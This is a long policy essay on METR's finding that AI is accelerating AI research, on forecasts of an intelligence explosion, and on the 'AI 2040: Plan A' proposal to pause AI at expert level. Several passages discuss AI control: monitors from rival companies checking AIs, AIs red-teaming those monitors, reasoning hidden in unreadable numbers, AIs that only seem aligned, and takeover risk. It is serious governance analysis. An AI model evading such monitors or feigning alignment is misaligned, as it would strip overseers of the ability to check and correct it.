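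Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. AI capabilities depend on both training compute and software, so if compute kept growing at its old rate and overall progress doubled, software must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour, so under the square-root assumption, labour would have to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

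Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. This gives her calculation some support, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and METR's evidence did not test the square-root rule that the calculation assumes. If the figure is right, it suggests that computing power is only a partial bottleneck, since extra labour still sped up progress when computing power grew no faster than before, though doubling the pace took about ten times as much labour. If the speed-up compounds as AI improves, Cotra's simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

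Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more cautious conclusion by examining each step of a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He now thinks better AI adds much more labour than he used to believe. He also thinks research effort improves AI slightly more than he had believed, because some recent progress came from improvements being easier to find.

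Davidson's view on whether labour can make up for scarce chips changed only a little. A doubling of the speed of progress rules out the strictest bottleneck view, which predicts that extra labour would achieve very little. But chips could still become the limit at three or five times the old speed, which Davidson always considered more plausible. He concludes that an explosion is "far from inevitable". He adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and he doubts the world could cope with that.

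The main weakness of METR's assessment is that outsiders can check little of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish an *r* of 0.7 from an *r* of 1.3.

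METR's other main measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of skilled work by about mid-2029 and a year by about mid-2031. In December 2025, AI Futures put the more recent doubling time at about four months, which would bring those dates forward to the second half of 2027 and late 2028.

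Those dates are estimates of when automated researchers might arrive, and they indicate only indirectly how soon superintelligence would follow. AI Futures is unsure even about the arrival, since replacing a coding staff might require a horizon of one month or a hundred years. The measure may also stop working when regulators most need it. Longer tasks cost more to write and to test on people, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely stopped measuring horizons by 2027. Nobody could then tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or had begun to grow much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly improving at work relevant to AI research and that this ability is getting harder to measure.

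### What the forecasters expect

Rodriguez and Cox report that in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. METR's assessment changed that date within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a speedup that puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

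Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Mowshowitz also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. This is a change for Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff Speeds* was for years the standard argument for a slow transition.

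Before METR published its assessment, Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long modelled the economics of AI, expected a much longer wait. On Patel's podcast in 2025, he put the full automation of remote work at about 2045. Mowshowitz notes that there are many other sceptics. One is Naam, who set out his view of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published in September, also before METR's assessment.

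These forecasts are closer than they seem because they concern different events. Kokotajlo's group predicts when AI could do AI research without people. Erdil's date was for all remote work, including work that a brilliant AI researcher might do badly. They do disagree about whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion, since Erdil has argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold it back.

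An early arrival of human-level AI also need not mean a short gap before superintelligence. In AI Futures' model the two tend to go together, because assumptions that bring automated coding sooner also make the later stages faster. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right. If human-level AI came later, the world would have many more chips, which could make the final step faster.

In the best-known early forecast of the gap, Davidson predicted in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are gradual at every point but still deadly. Davidson's model put human-level AI at about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and AI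 Futures reports that with updated figures the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His prediction that the last step would be the quickest has held up better among forecasters than his dates.

### How much of the warning a regulator could use

The forecast gap of two months may be enough time for an agency that monitors continuously and can order an immediate stop. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect missing weapons material within about a month. Detection has been much slower for AI. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than the entire forecast gap, even with the company's cooperation.

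Anthropic's early warning of risks from automated research may have been delayed even longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Around the same time, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already met this further threshold.

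The time that remains after such delays depends on facts that researchers could establish in the next year or two:

| Finding | Effect on the warning time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of software efficiency take longer each time while chips stay fixed | Longer | *r* is below 1 |
| Progress stalls when laboratories add AI labour without chips | Longer | Experiments are the bottleneck |
| The best new algorithms work only in larger training runs | Longer | Developers have to wait for more hardware |
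| Progress keeps speeding up while research compute grows at its old rate | Shorter | Labour is substituting for chips |
| AI chooses open-ended experiments better than top researchers do | Shorter | Each experiment yields more |
| AI also speeds up the design and production of chips | Shorter | The hardware limit rises as well |

The evidence on research taste is mixed so far. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. On Epoch's own research tasks, which are more open-ended, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. If that weakness lasts, people will have to keep directing the research, and their pace will limit it. A regulator could track the weakness fairly cheaply by having experts rate the experiments that AI proposes,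 without knowing whether a person or a model proposed them.

The most informative test would be to hold a laboratory's research chips constant for several months while its AI labour grew, and measure whether progress sped up. Competing companies have little reason to run this test, since it would mean giving up chips they could use. But they already record most of the data needed for a rough answer, including how many chips each team uses and how much work AI does. Anthropic withheld such figures from the public to protect its lead, though it let METR see them. A government could require every leading developer to report them monthly to an inspector, who would then get them sooner without rivals seeing them.

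An agency could also act at an earlier milestone, such as fully automated coding instead of top-expert ability. Lifland's estimates from December 2025 imply a 70% chance that this would leave more than a year before superintelligence. But the agency would have to act on weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, and might stop a developer whose progress was about to slow down anyway. It might also stop AI short of human level, because a system that writes all of a company's code could still be worse than an ordinary office worker at reading a diagram.

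## AI 2040: Plan A, a long stop at the level of top human experts

The forecasters who expect superintelligence two months after top-expert-dominating AI have also published a plan to extend that gap to years. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China slow AI down together, stop for several years at the level of the best human experts, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. It is the most detailed proposal for stopping AI near human level.

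Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as "slow everything down". That is accurate about AI research but misleading about the economy, because the plan lets companies sell AI as good as any human expert and run an enormous number of copies.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the story's text, says that the American government in the story is assumed to make only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that apart from the main recommendations, the story is the group's forecast of what would happen if governments adopted them.

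### From the deal to the pause

In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president offers China a joint system of regulation. China has reason to accept because it shares some of the American fears about the pace of change, and because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in computing power. Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders would want such a deal today, since they probably do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe their position will improve with time.

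Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. China would be more likely to believe a government that had already made some sacrifices, and the rules would already be in force if a breakthrough came during the negotiations.

The two governments then have to find the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so Washington and Beijing can order these businesses to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. Both countries move their chips to licensed sites that the other may inspect. Smuggling could undermine this even if both governments were sincere, because the Chinese government could not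 prove it wasn't hiding smuggled chips if it didn't know where they were.

In the story, all training of new models stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install monitoring equipment. The crudest way to verify a halt is for inspectors to touch the chips and check that they are cold, which needs no new technology but would cut off every customer. Engineers instead fit existing data centres with devices that let them serve customers but not carry out large training runs, and they build new, monitored data centres for training. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would need six to 18 months to get this system working, and Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. A halt of only six months therefore assumes that somebody started the work in advance.

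When training resumes, the training data centres publish running logs of their activity, including the design of each model, how developers train it and which alignment techniques they use. Customers' conversations stay private. The finished models also stay private, because anyone with a copy could remove its safeguards.

Kokotajlo prefers public logs to ordinary auditors because a company could misbehave between monthly visits. A small group of officials might also fail to recognise dangerous work disguised as alignment research, whereas rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to expose it. Some of his co-authors thought that normal auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo thinks full transparency may be the part of the plan least likely to happen.

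Publishing every method also gives the best research to anyone running a secret project. To limit this, the two governments try to get most improvements from larger training runs rather than new algorithms, since a secret laboratory could copy a published method but couldn't obtain a hundred million chips. Kokotajlo also suspects that existing safety techniques are more likely to keep working on larger models of a familiar kind than on new kinds of model.

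From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared capability ceiling at the same rate and time. Existing companies still train the models, and people everywhere can use them. Other countries join the arrangement, but it has no global regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, watches what the others allow and complains when it is worried.

In the mid-2030s AI reaches the level of top human experts, and the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. The pause has no fixed length, and it continues if nobody solves alignment. Kokotajlo recalls that the group's modelling put the best total delay at around ten years. He would extend the pause if alignment research were going badly or if people were frightened by the pace of change, and shorten it if alignment looked solid and the deal were about to collapse.

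### Why experts might be governable and superintelligence not

Kokotajlo calls this level a "sweet spot". AI as good as top experts would be strong enough to transform the economy and do alignment research, but weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary methods.

His main argument is that human experts can check an AI's work on tasks they also do. They can examine the result and say what the AI should have done. Engineers can therefore build a system of monitors, have other AIs try to get past it, see which attempts succeed and repair the gaps. In the plan, several AIs from different companies watch every AI at work. With a superintelligence, nobody could reliably tell a good answer from a harmful one, so engineers could not tell whether the monitors had failed.

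Alexander adds that top-expert AI would be similar enough to current models that current alignment techniques would more or less keep working. If those techniques failed, secure data centres would contain the AI, although they could not contain a superintelligence.

A slower pace would also let developers choose safety over efficiency. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which monitors can read. Kokotajlo imagines a new design that is five times as efficient but passes its reasoning along as numbers that people cannot read. A company in a race would have to adopt it. Under Plan A, companies could keep the readable design.

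Once researchers had working controls, they would retrain and examine the AIs until the AIs were honest in practice, though with no guarantee of honesty in unfamiliar situations. They would then put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, hoping to find designs that could be proved, or nearly proved, to behave well. Everything after that depends on the AIs really being honest. Kokotajlo says that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, expect the plan to fail before this point because decision makers will approve AIs that only seem aligned.

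The argument about checking is sound for a single task, but it has two weaknesses. One is that AI abilities are uneven. Kokotajlo asks listeners to imagine an AI exactly as good as a top expert in basically every profession. By the time a real system's weakest skills reached that level, its strongest would probably be far beyond human ability, and experts might be unable to follow its best work. A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands, but there is no such check for a business strategy or a plan for alignment research. For experts to be able to judge the work, the ceiling would have to apply to the system's strongest skills. Its weaker skills would then fall short of expert level, which would reduce the economic benefit.

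The other weakness is that there would be too much work for humans to check. If Kokotajlo's billion AI researchers did 100 billion person-years of work a year, each of a million human reviewers would be responsible for 100,000 years of it. They could examine only a tiny sample, so AIs would have to do nearly all the checking. Monitors from different companies help only if they do not share faults, and companies that read one another's published methods may well build similar models.

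### The estimates

The group and its supporters put numbers on most of the plan's important assumptions:

| What they estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of the world's useful AI computing power that is in large data centres | About 99% |
| Share of existing AI chips that inspectors could trace | 98.5% |
| Chance that a secret project succeeds, as the scenario describes it | Under 10% |
| Chance that governments carry out something like Plan A | 5–20% |
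| Chance of total catastrophe even if they do | About 15% |

The 99% is the share of computing power in big companies' data centres, rather than on laptops or in small firms' server rooms. The 98.5% is the share of existing chips that inspectors could find, wherever they are. Alexander treats the other 1.5% as chips that a government has hidden. Neither figure measures how well inspectors would understand what the chips were doing.

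In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research, so the known projects have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the secret one. Alexander reports that the group expects such a project to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo's more general reply to people who fear secret projects is that if a project with so few chips could build superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in months with the chips they have. He concludes that these people should fear having no deal even more. This is a good argument for a deal, but it does not show that the deal could last ten years. If progress needs few chips, a secret project could succeed while everyone else was pausing.

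The AI Futures Project concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile, because a secret project would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough. A reader of the group's blog objects that China might sign the deal and cheat just to slow America down, whether or not its secret project succeeded. This motive is weaker than it sounds, because the deal would also slow China's known companies. But a small chance of success is not enough to deter a government that has little to lose, so deterrence also depends on how likely cheating is to be discovered and what happens afterwards.

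The last two estimates in the table are guesses, and Kokotajlo says the authors disagree about them. He compares the 15% to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, the figures give a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt something like the plan and avoid catastrophe. Overall, Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

The group has some evidence from war games, in which participants play governments, companies and the AIs. Of about 100 games, roughly ten began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but not always well. In about two of them, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. Few researchers could work with the AIs, alignment made little progress, and a new American administration then removed the limits and lost control. In another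 game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

These games can reveal ways to fail that the planners missed, but they are poor evidence for a probability. Only about ten were played, and whoever plays the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned. The games also begin with the agreement already in place, and Kokotajlo considers reaching that agreement unlikely.

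### Who decides what is safe

Inspectors who can see every chip must still decide whether the work on it is dangerous. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve an AI that looks safe but is not. He thinks this is most likely in the early years, before officials and scientists have much experience.

He gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AIs to keep learning on the job. The method makes them much more capable, but it also breaks many existing alignment techniques. The project becomes known almost at once through the published logs. But suppose the Chinese regulator considers it safe and the American regulator disagrees. The two governments argue, and the Americans might threaten tariffs or new export controls. The research goes ahead unless it frightens the Americans enough to risk the whole deal.

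The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see all computing power but not how they would decide what to permit. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, lists what the two sides would still have to settle, including who sets the capability thresholds, who inspects sites with military links and who keeps the lead. He also argues that the concessions that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

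Kokotajlo deliberately left the decisions to bargaining. He expects governments to begin by arguing over each case and to develop a more formal process later, with technical experts making the judgements. He is willing to change the terms if one side finds them too generous. He responds to concerns about regulators' mistakes by arguing that any plan to build superintelligence relies on somebody's judgement. Under other plans, the judge is often the company itself, or an official with less information and time. He says anyone who finds the risk of mistakes unacceptable should support a complete shutdown.

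This is a reasonable defence of Plan A against faster plans, but a weaker defence of the shared ceiling. Two governments cannot raise a ceiling at the same rate without agreeing how to measure ability, and the same test results can put a model above or below human level depending on how examiners combine them. Each government would have reason to prefer the scoring that favoured its own companies. They could avoid some of these disputes by expressing the ceiling as a limit on training compute and lowering that limit whenever the logs showed that algorithms had improved. A compute limit would be easier to verify, but the pause is supposed to begin at a particular level of ability, and someone would still have to judge when AI had reached it.

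### The economy during the pause

The economy would keep growing after a stop at expert level, because companies could keep adding AI workers. Kokotajlo expects their numbers to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can produce chips and robots. An AI workforce that began at 1% the size of the human workforce and doubled yearly would overtake it within seven years. From then on, the whole economy would grow nearly as fast as the AI workforce.

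In the scenario, output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments then limit growth to roughly one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for computing power and robots, partly because they are concerned about the balance of power. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The countries also confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them can monitor.

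In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, compared with an employment rate of 62% in 2027. The permits fund a "citizens' dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend grows much faster than output because the group ties it to computing power. The dollar amounts are best read as a sign of how rich the group thinks this world would be.

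In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz considers the economic projections too optimistic, though not crazy, and thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. The plan's safety argument does not depend on the projected wealth, but its political support might, since the dividend makes the loss of most jobs tolerable.

Several features of this world would help keep the limit on AI capability in place. Many companies in many countries would sell similar AI, so none could easily dominate the rest. People would become richer every year without anyone building a more capable system. Voters who lived on a dividend tied to computing power would have reason to want more chips, but no immediate need for superintelligence. Kokotajlo argues that with each year the deal lasted, governments would have more to lose if it broke down.

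But most people would no longer have any work to withhold. Kokotajlo warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are only "mouths to feed". He hopes that the dividend, open research and honest AI advisers would protect democracy, but all of these would depend on the governments they are supposed to restrain. In the scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters make politicians take the test. Kokotajlo admits that rulers could instead have used the detectors to find and remove disloyal officials.

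The limit would also have to last through the American elections of 2032 and 2036. A candidate could promise that superintelligence would cure ageing, or argue that alignment was already good enough. Kokotajlo describes a possible breakdown in which a president who favours AI accepts a company's safety case, other countries are not quite frightened enough to stop it, and everybody hopes the company is right.

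Even a government that complied with the deal might have something close to superintelligence, since a billion expert-level AIs working together could meet Google DeepMind's definition. The world could therefore plausibly stop at the mid-2030s level for some years while people work on alignment, but that level would not be stable in the long run. The group does not claim that it would be, and Alexander thinks the world should get what it wants from the deal within a decade or two.

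### Plan A or a complete stop

The scenario compares Plan A with several alternatives, most of which involve racing China in some form. The exception is Plan S, for "shut it all down". In the group's version, companies may keep using existing models and build data centres to run them, but may not create new models. Kokotajlo thinks that even under Plan S, AI would bring changes on the scale of the internet over the following 20 years, because people have barely begun to explore what current AI can do.

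Alexander is sympathetic to Plan S and grants that it would spare people much of the upheaval of Plan A. His main objection is that it would not last, and he compares it to arms control treaties. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a shutdown collapsed after a similar time, the race would resume, and researchers might have learned little about alignment.

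Alexander gives three other reasons not to wait too long:

- A secret project might eventually succeed. Under Plan A, the known projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of it, though not by too much, because it would probably copy their work.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving. If a university's computers could one day train a dangerous AI, no inspector could find every site, and preventing that might require authoritarian controls.
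- AI could reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. These add up during a long delay, while the danger from AI falls as alignment research advances.

The argument about treaties is weaker than it looks because it also applies to Plan A, which needs the deal to last from 2029 to 2040. An agreement as durable as START would last that long, but one like the Iran deal would not. An agreement that lasted 30 years would also allow a much longer stop than Plan A proposes. Kokotajlo accepts this and says that if he became convinced countries could make stable deals lasting decades, that would be a strong argument for something much more like Plan S.

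The choice also depends on whether building more capable AI early in the deal helps researchers make it safe. If they can learn most of what they need from existing models, Plan A adds risk for little benefit. Regulators who are bad at judging risk are another reason to prefer a shutdown, since they can't mistakenly approve a dangerous system if they approve none. The two plans are most similar when supporters of Plan S want a stop of only several years, followed by cautious progress. The main disagreement is then about how capable AI should be when the long stop begins.

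Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would settle on wrong answers and push on when they should back off. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes has a chance. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more hopeful. He argues that verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest badly. The war games give this some support, because the players who limited computing power without transparency were among those who failed.

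Soares's hope requires leaders to stop partway, when AI is already very profitable and the next improvement looks safe. Plan A allows this, since governments can hold the capability ceiling where it is at any time. But if the deal collapsed in 2035, the world would have AI close to the level of top experts, published instructions for training it and far more chips than in 2029. Under Plan S, the world would have roughly the models of 2029. After such a collapse, Plan A would leave people safer than Plan S only if six years of alignment research were worth more than the time lost.

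## What a long stop does to the danger if it breaks down

In a July 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the world could be in more danger if Plan A collapsed than if nobody had made the deal. Under Plan A, governments hold back AI research but let companies keep building data centres. Computing power therefore accumulates while the deal lasts, and all of it would be available for a race to superintelligence if the deal ended. Davidson compares this stockpile to dry tinder that people pile up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

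This worry predates Plan A. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* found that if human-level AI is near, a pause on software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of later progress, partly because developers can run more AI researchers from the start.

### From a year to two weeks

Davidson takes both inputs for his calculation from the AI Futures Project. One is the growth of computing power under the plan, about fivefold a year from 2030 through 2033 and then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. The first three years of fivefold growth multiply the stock by 125, which he rounds to 100. The fourth year, followed by six years at about 1.6-fold, multiplies it by nearly 80, which he also rounds to 100. By 2040 the world would have roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030.

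The calculation also assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By 2033, computing power would have grown a hundredfold, which is two tenfold increases, so an explosion that began then would be about 25 times (5²) as fast as one in 2030. By 2040, there would have been four tenfold increases, and an explosion would be about 625 times (5⁴) as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

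The figure for 2040 is very sensitive to the fivefold estimate, because the calculation applies it four times. Lower estimates would give these results for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | Duration if it began in 2033 | Duration if it began in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |

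The calculation also assumes that extra chips speed up every step, but Amdahl's law applies here too. If steps that chips cannot shorten made up 5% of the original year, the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. "Under a day" is therefore probably too short, but a few weeks instead of a year is quite plausible. In that case, the chips added in the first three years of building, up to 2033, would create most of the extra danger.

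Daniel Kokotajlo does not dispute the basic problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he estimates that developers a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 because of the additional chips, even without any improvement in the AIs themselves.

### Forbidden algorithms and more possible defectors

Under Plan A, companies publish some algorithms whose use governments forbid. These algorithms form a second stockpile, and a developer that broke the deal could start using all of them almost at once.

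The size of this stockpile depends on how much research continues. The AI Futures Project expects companies to look for fewer new algorithms once they cannot keep them secret. But many researchers like to publish, and DeepMind and OpenAI had to let them do so in their early years to attract staff. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a podcast host raised this point with Romeo Dean, who worked on the scenario. Dean reportedly found it compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. If regulators banned the use of new methods but allowed the research, each banned method would add to the stockpile.

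The number of projects that could cause an intelligence explosion would grow too, as more companies and countries caught up. Suppose each capable project had a 1% chance per year of defecting. The chance of at least one defection in ten years would be 26% with three projects and 87% with 20. The 1% is illustrative, and projects in the same country would not decide independently, but spreading AI widely makes it harder to rely on everybody's restraint.

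Davidson adds that the fear of defection could itself lead a government to defect. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage, a government that suspected its rival of trying would be tempted to defect first.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson raised this problem with the AI Futures Project when he commented on a draft. The project's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began, so that any new race starts with roughly the chips of 2029.

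Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a similar form of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging it. They think such sabotage is already relatively easy. Plan A would deliberately make it easier in two ways.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes one technical option, cryptographic software that would let new chips work only while they kept receiving a coded message from the rival country. China could switch off American chips at any time by ceasing to send the message, and the United States could do the same to Chinese chips.

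The other method is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and for China to build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would move to seize the other's sites, and the owners would presumably destroy their chips to keep the enemy from getting them. Kokotajlo prefers this to building the data centres at home, because Chinese missiles landing outside Washington could start a world war. He is not committed to Canada, and thinks several countries would want to host them in return for money and some influence over AI. He recommends using both methods, since politicians may distrust a technical switch that somebody could hack.

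### Detecting, acting and choosing to act

Davidson first questions whether anyone would detect a violation quickly enough. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if the explosion were only half finished, the defector could have copied its models and new algorithms to a safe place, giving it a head start after the data centres were gone.

Kokotajlo answers that rival companies would be watching the plan's public logs. The logs should work well against a company that openly did something alarming. But a government that planned to defect would tamper with the monitoring first, and by then it might have millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in it. Davidson suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to help with such searches, though he admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring would need the same kind of help.

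Even accurate monitoring might not give a clear answer. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence depends on radar stations that can detect a launch, and each side knows the other has them. An intelligence explosion has no equally clear sign. Governments would rely on a panel of experts who often disagree, and a leader would have to decide whether to destroy much of the economy on their advice.

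The next difficulty is destroying the chips in time. A defector could secretly disable the technical switch, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military away from its own data centres and their host country. This gets harder once a third power can produce a fast explosion. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's computing power alone, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

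Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to punish a country that broke the deal. The comparison with nuclear deterrence weakens the case for the plan here. The United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. Under Plan A, if the United States broke the deal, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that the United States would then destroy Chinese ones. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would therefore prevent the punishment and protect the country that cheated.

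Destroying the data centres would not be enough, either. A defector with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly build more, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and would lose its own in return. By the late 2030s this could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls on its chips as a small early example of the political resistance to expect.

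Mutual destruction of chips would not improve China's chances in a later race either. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage that its rival cannot reach. These are divided as chips were before the deal, with 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If each country destroyed the rival chips it could reach, only the stored ones would be left, and China would fall from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it.

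Suppose China's leaders thought an unchecked explosion had a 60% chance of ending in disaster, and that destroying the chips would reduce this to 30%, since the defector might already have copied its models. Acting would make sense for them only if it did less than 30% as much harm as the disaster would. The harm from acting would grow as the economy came to depend on AI. The threat could therefore become less believable just as the growing stockpile made it more important, unless leaders also became much more frightened of a fast explosion.

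Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and says it is meant to be. If destroying chips were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants each major power to be able to stop something it finds terrifying, and to use ordinary diplomacy for everything else. He also concedes that other countries might be "too chicken" to act if they thought a developer's plan was probably safe. Even then, he says, people would have studied the problem for several years, so the risk would at least be lower than it is now.

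This is a good answer to the charge that governments would destroy data centres too readily. It is less convincing about breakdowns, because it assumes that a government's willingness to act will match the real danger. Leaders might underestimate the risk, hold back because voters had stopped worrying about AI, or take three days to decide.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter thinks good enough verification would solve most of these problems. Verification would help detect violations, but it could not make a president willing to wreck the economy. Davidson suggests that, as the stockpile grows, governments could hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb data centres after a violation without asking anyone. That would make the threat more credible, but false alarms would become extremely damaging. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would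 have about a 31% chance of at least one over ten years.

Governments could also use the power to destroy chips for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than America's, so China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says the plan would let any one of a few powers trigger a "global compute winter". He still prefers it to plans that would let those powers cut off selected people while exempting themselves.

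Davidson also worries that China could win the race after a breakdown. During the stop, China would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power, and published research would bring it level in algorithms. If the chips survived, China would enter the race much stronger than it is today. Even if they were destroyed, it would keep the algorithms and probably the best chip technology. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would produce a single global dictator, but he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

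### Freezing chips instead of algorithms

The obvious alternative is to reverse the plan, so that governments ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, developers would have roughly the chips they started with, and building more would take a long time. Davidson leans towards starting this way. Kokotajlo calls it "a very reasonable alternative plan". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's criticism among those the AI Futures Project finds constructive.

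Besides his suspicion that familiar kinds of model are safer, Kokotajlo has two reasons to prefer growth in hardware:

- Nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Once researchers have found a more capable kind of AI, governments cannot return to the earlier position by destroying buildings.
- Safe methods may be inefficient. If a reliable technique needed ten times as much computing power, a world that was still building data centres could afford it within a year or two. A world with a fixed number of chips would have to do a tenth as much with AI.

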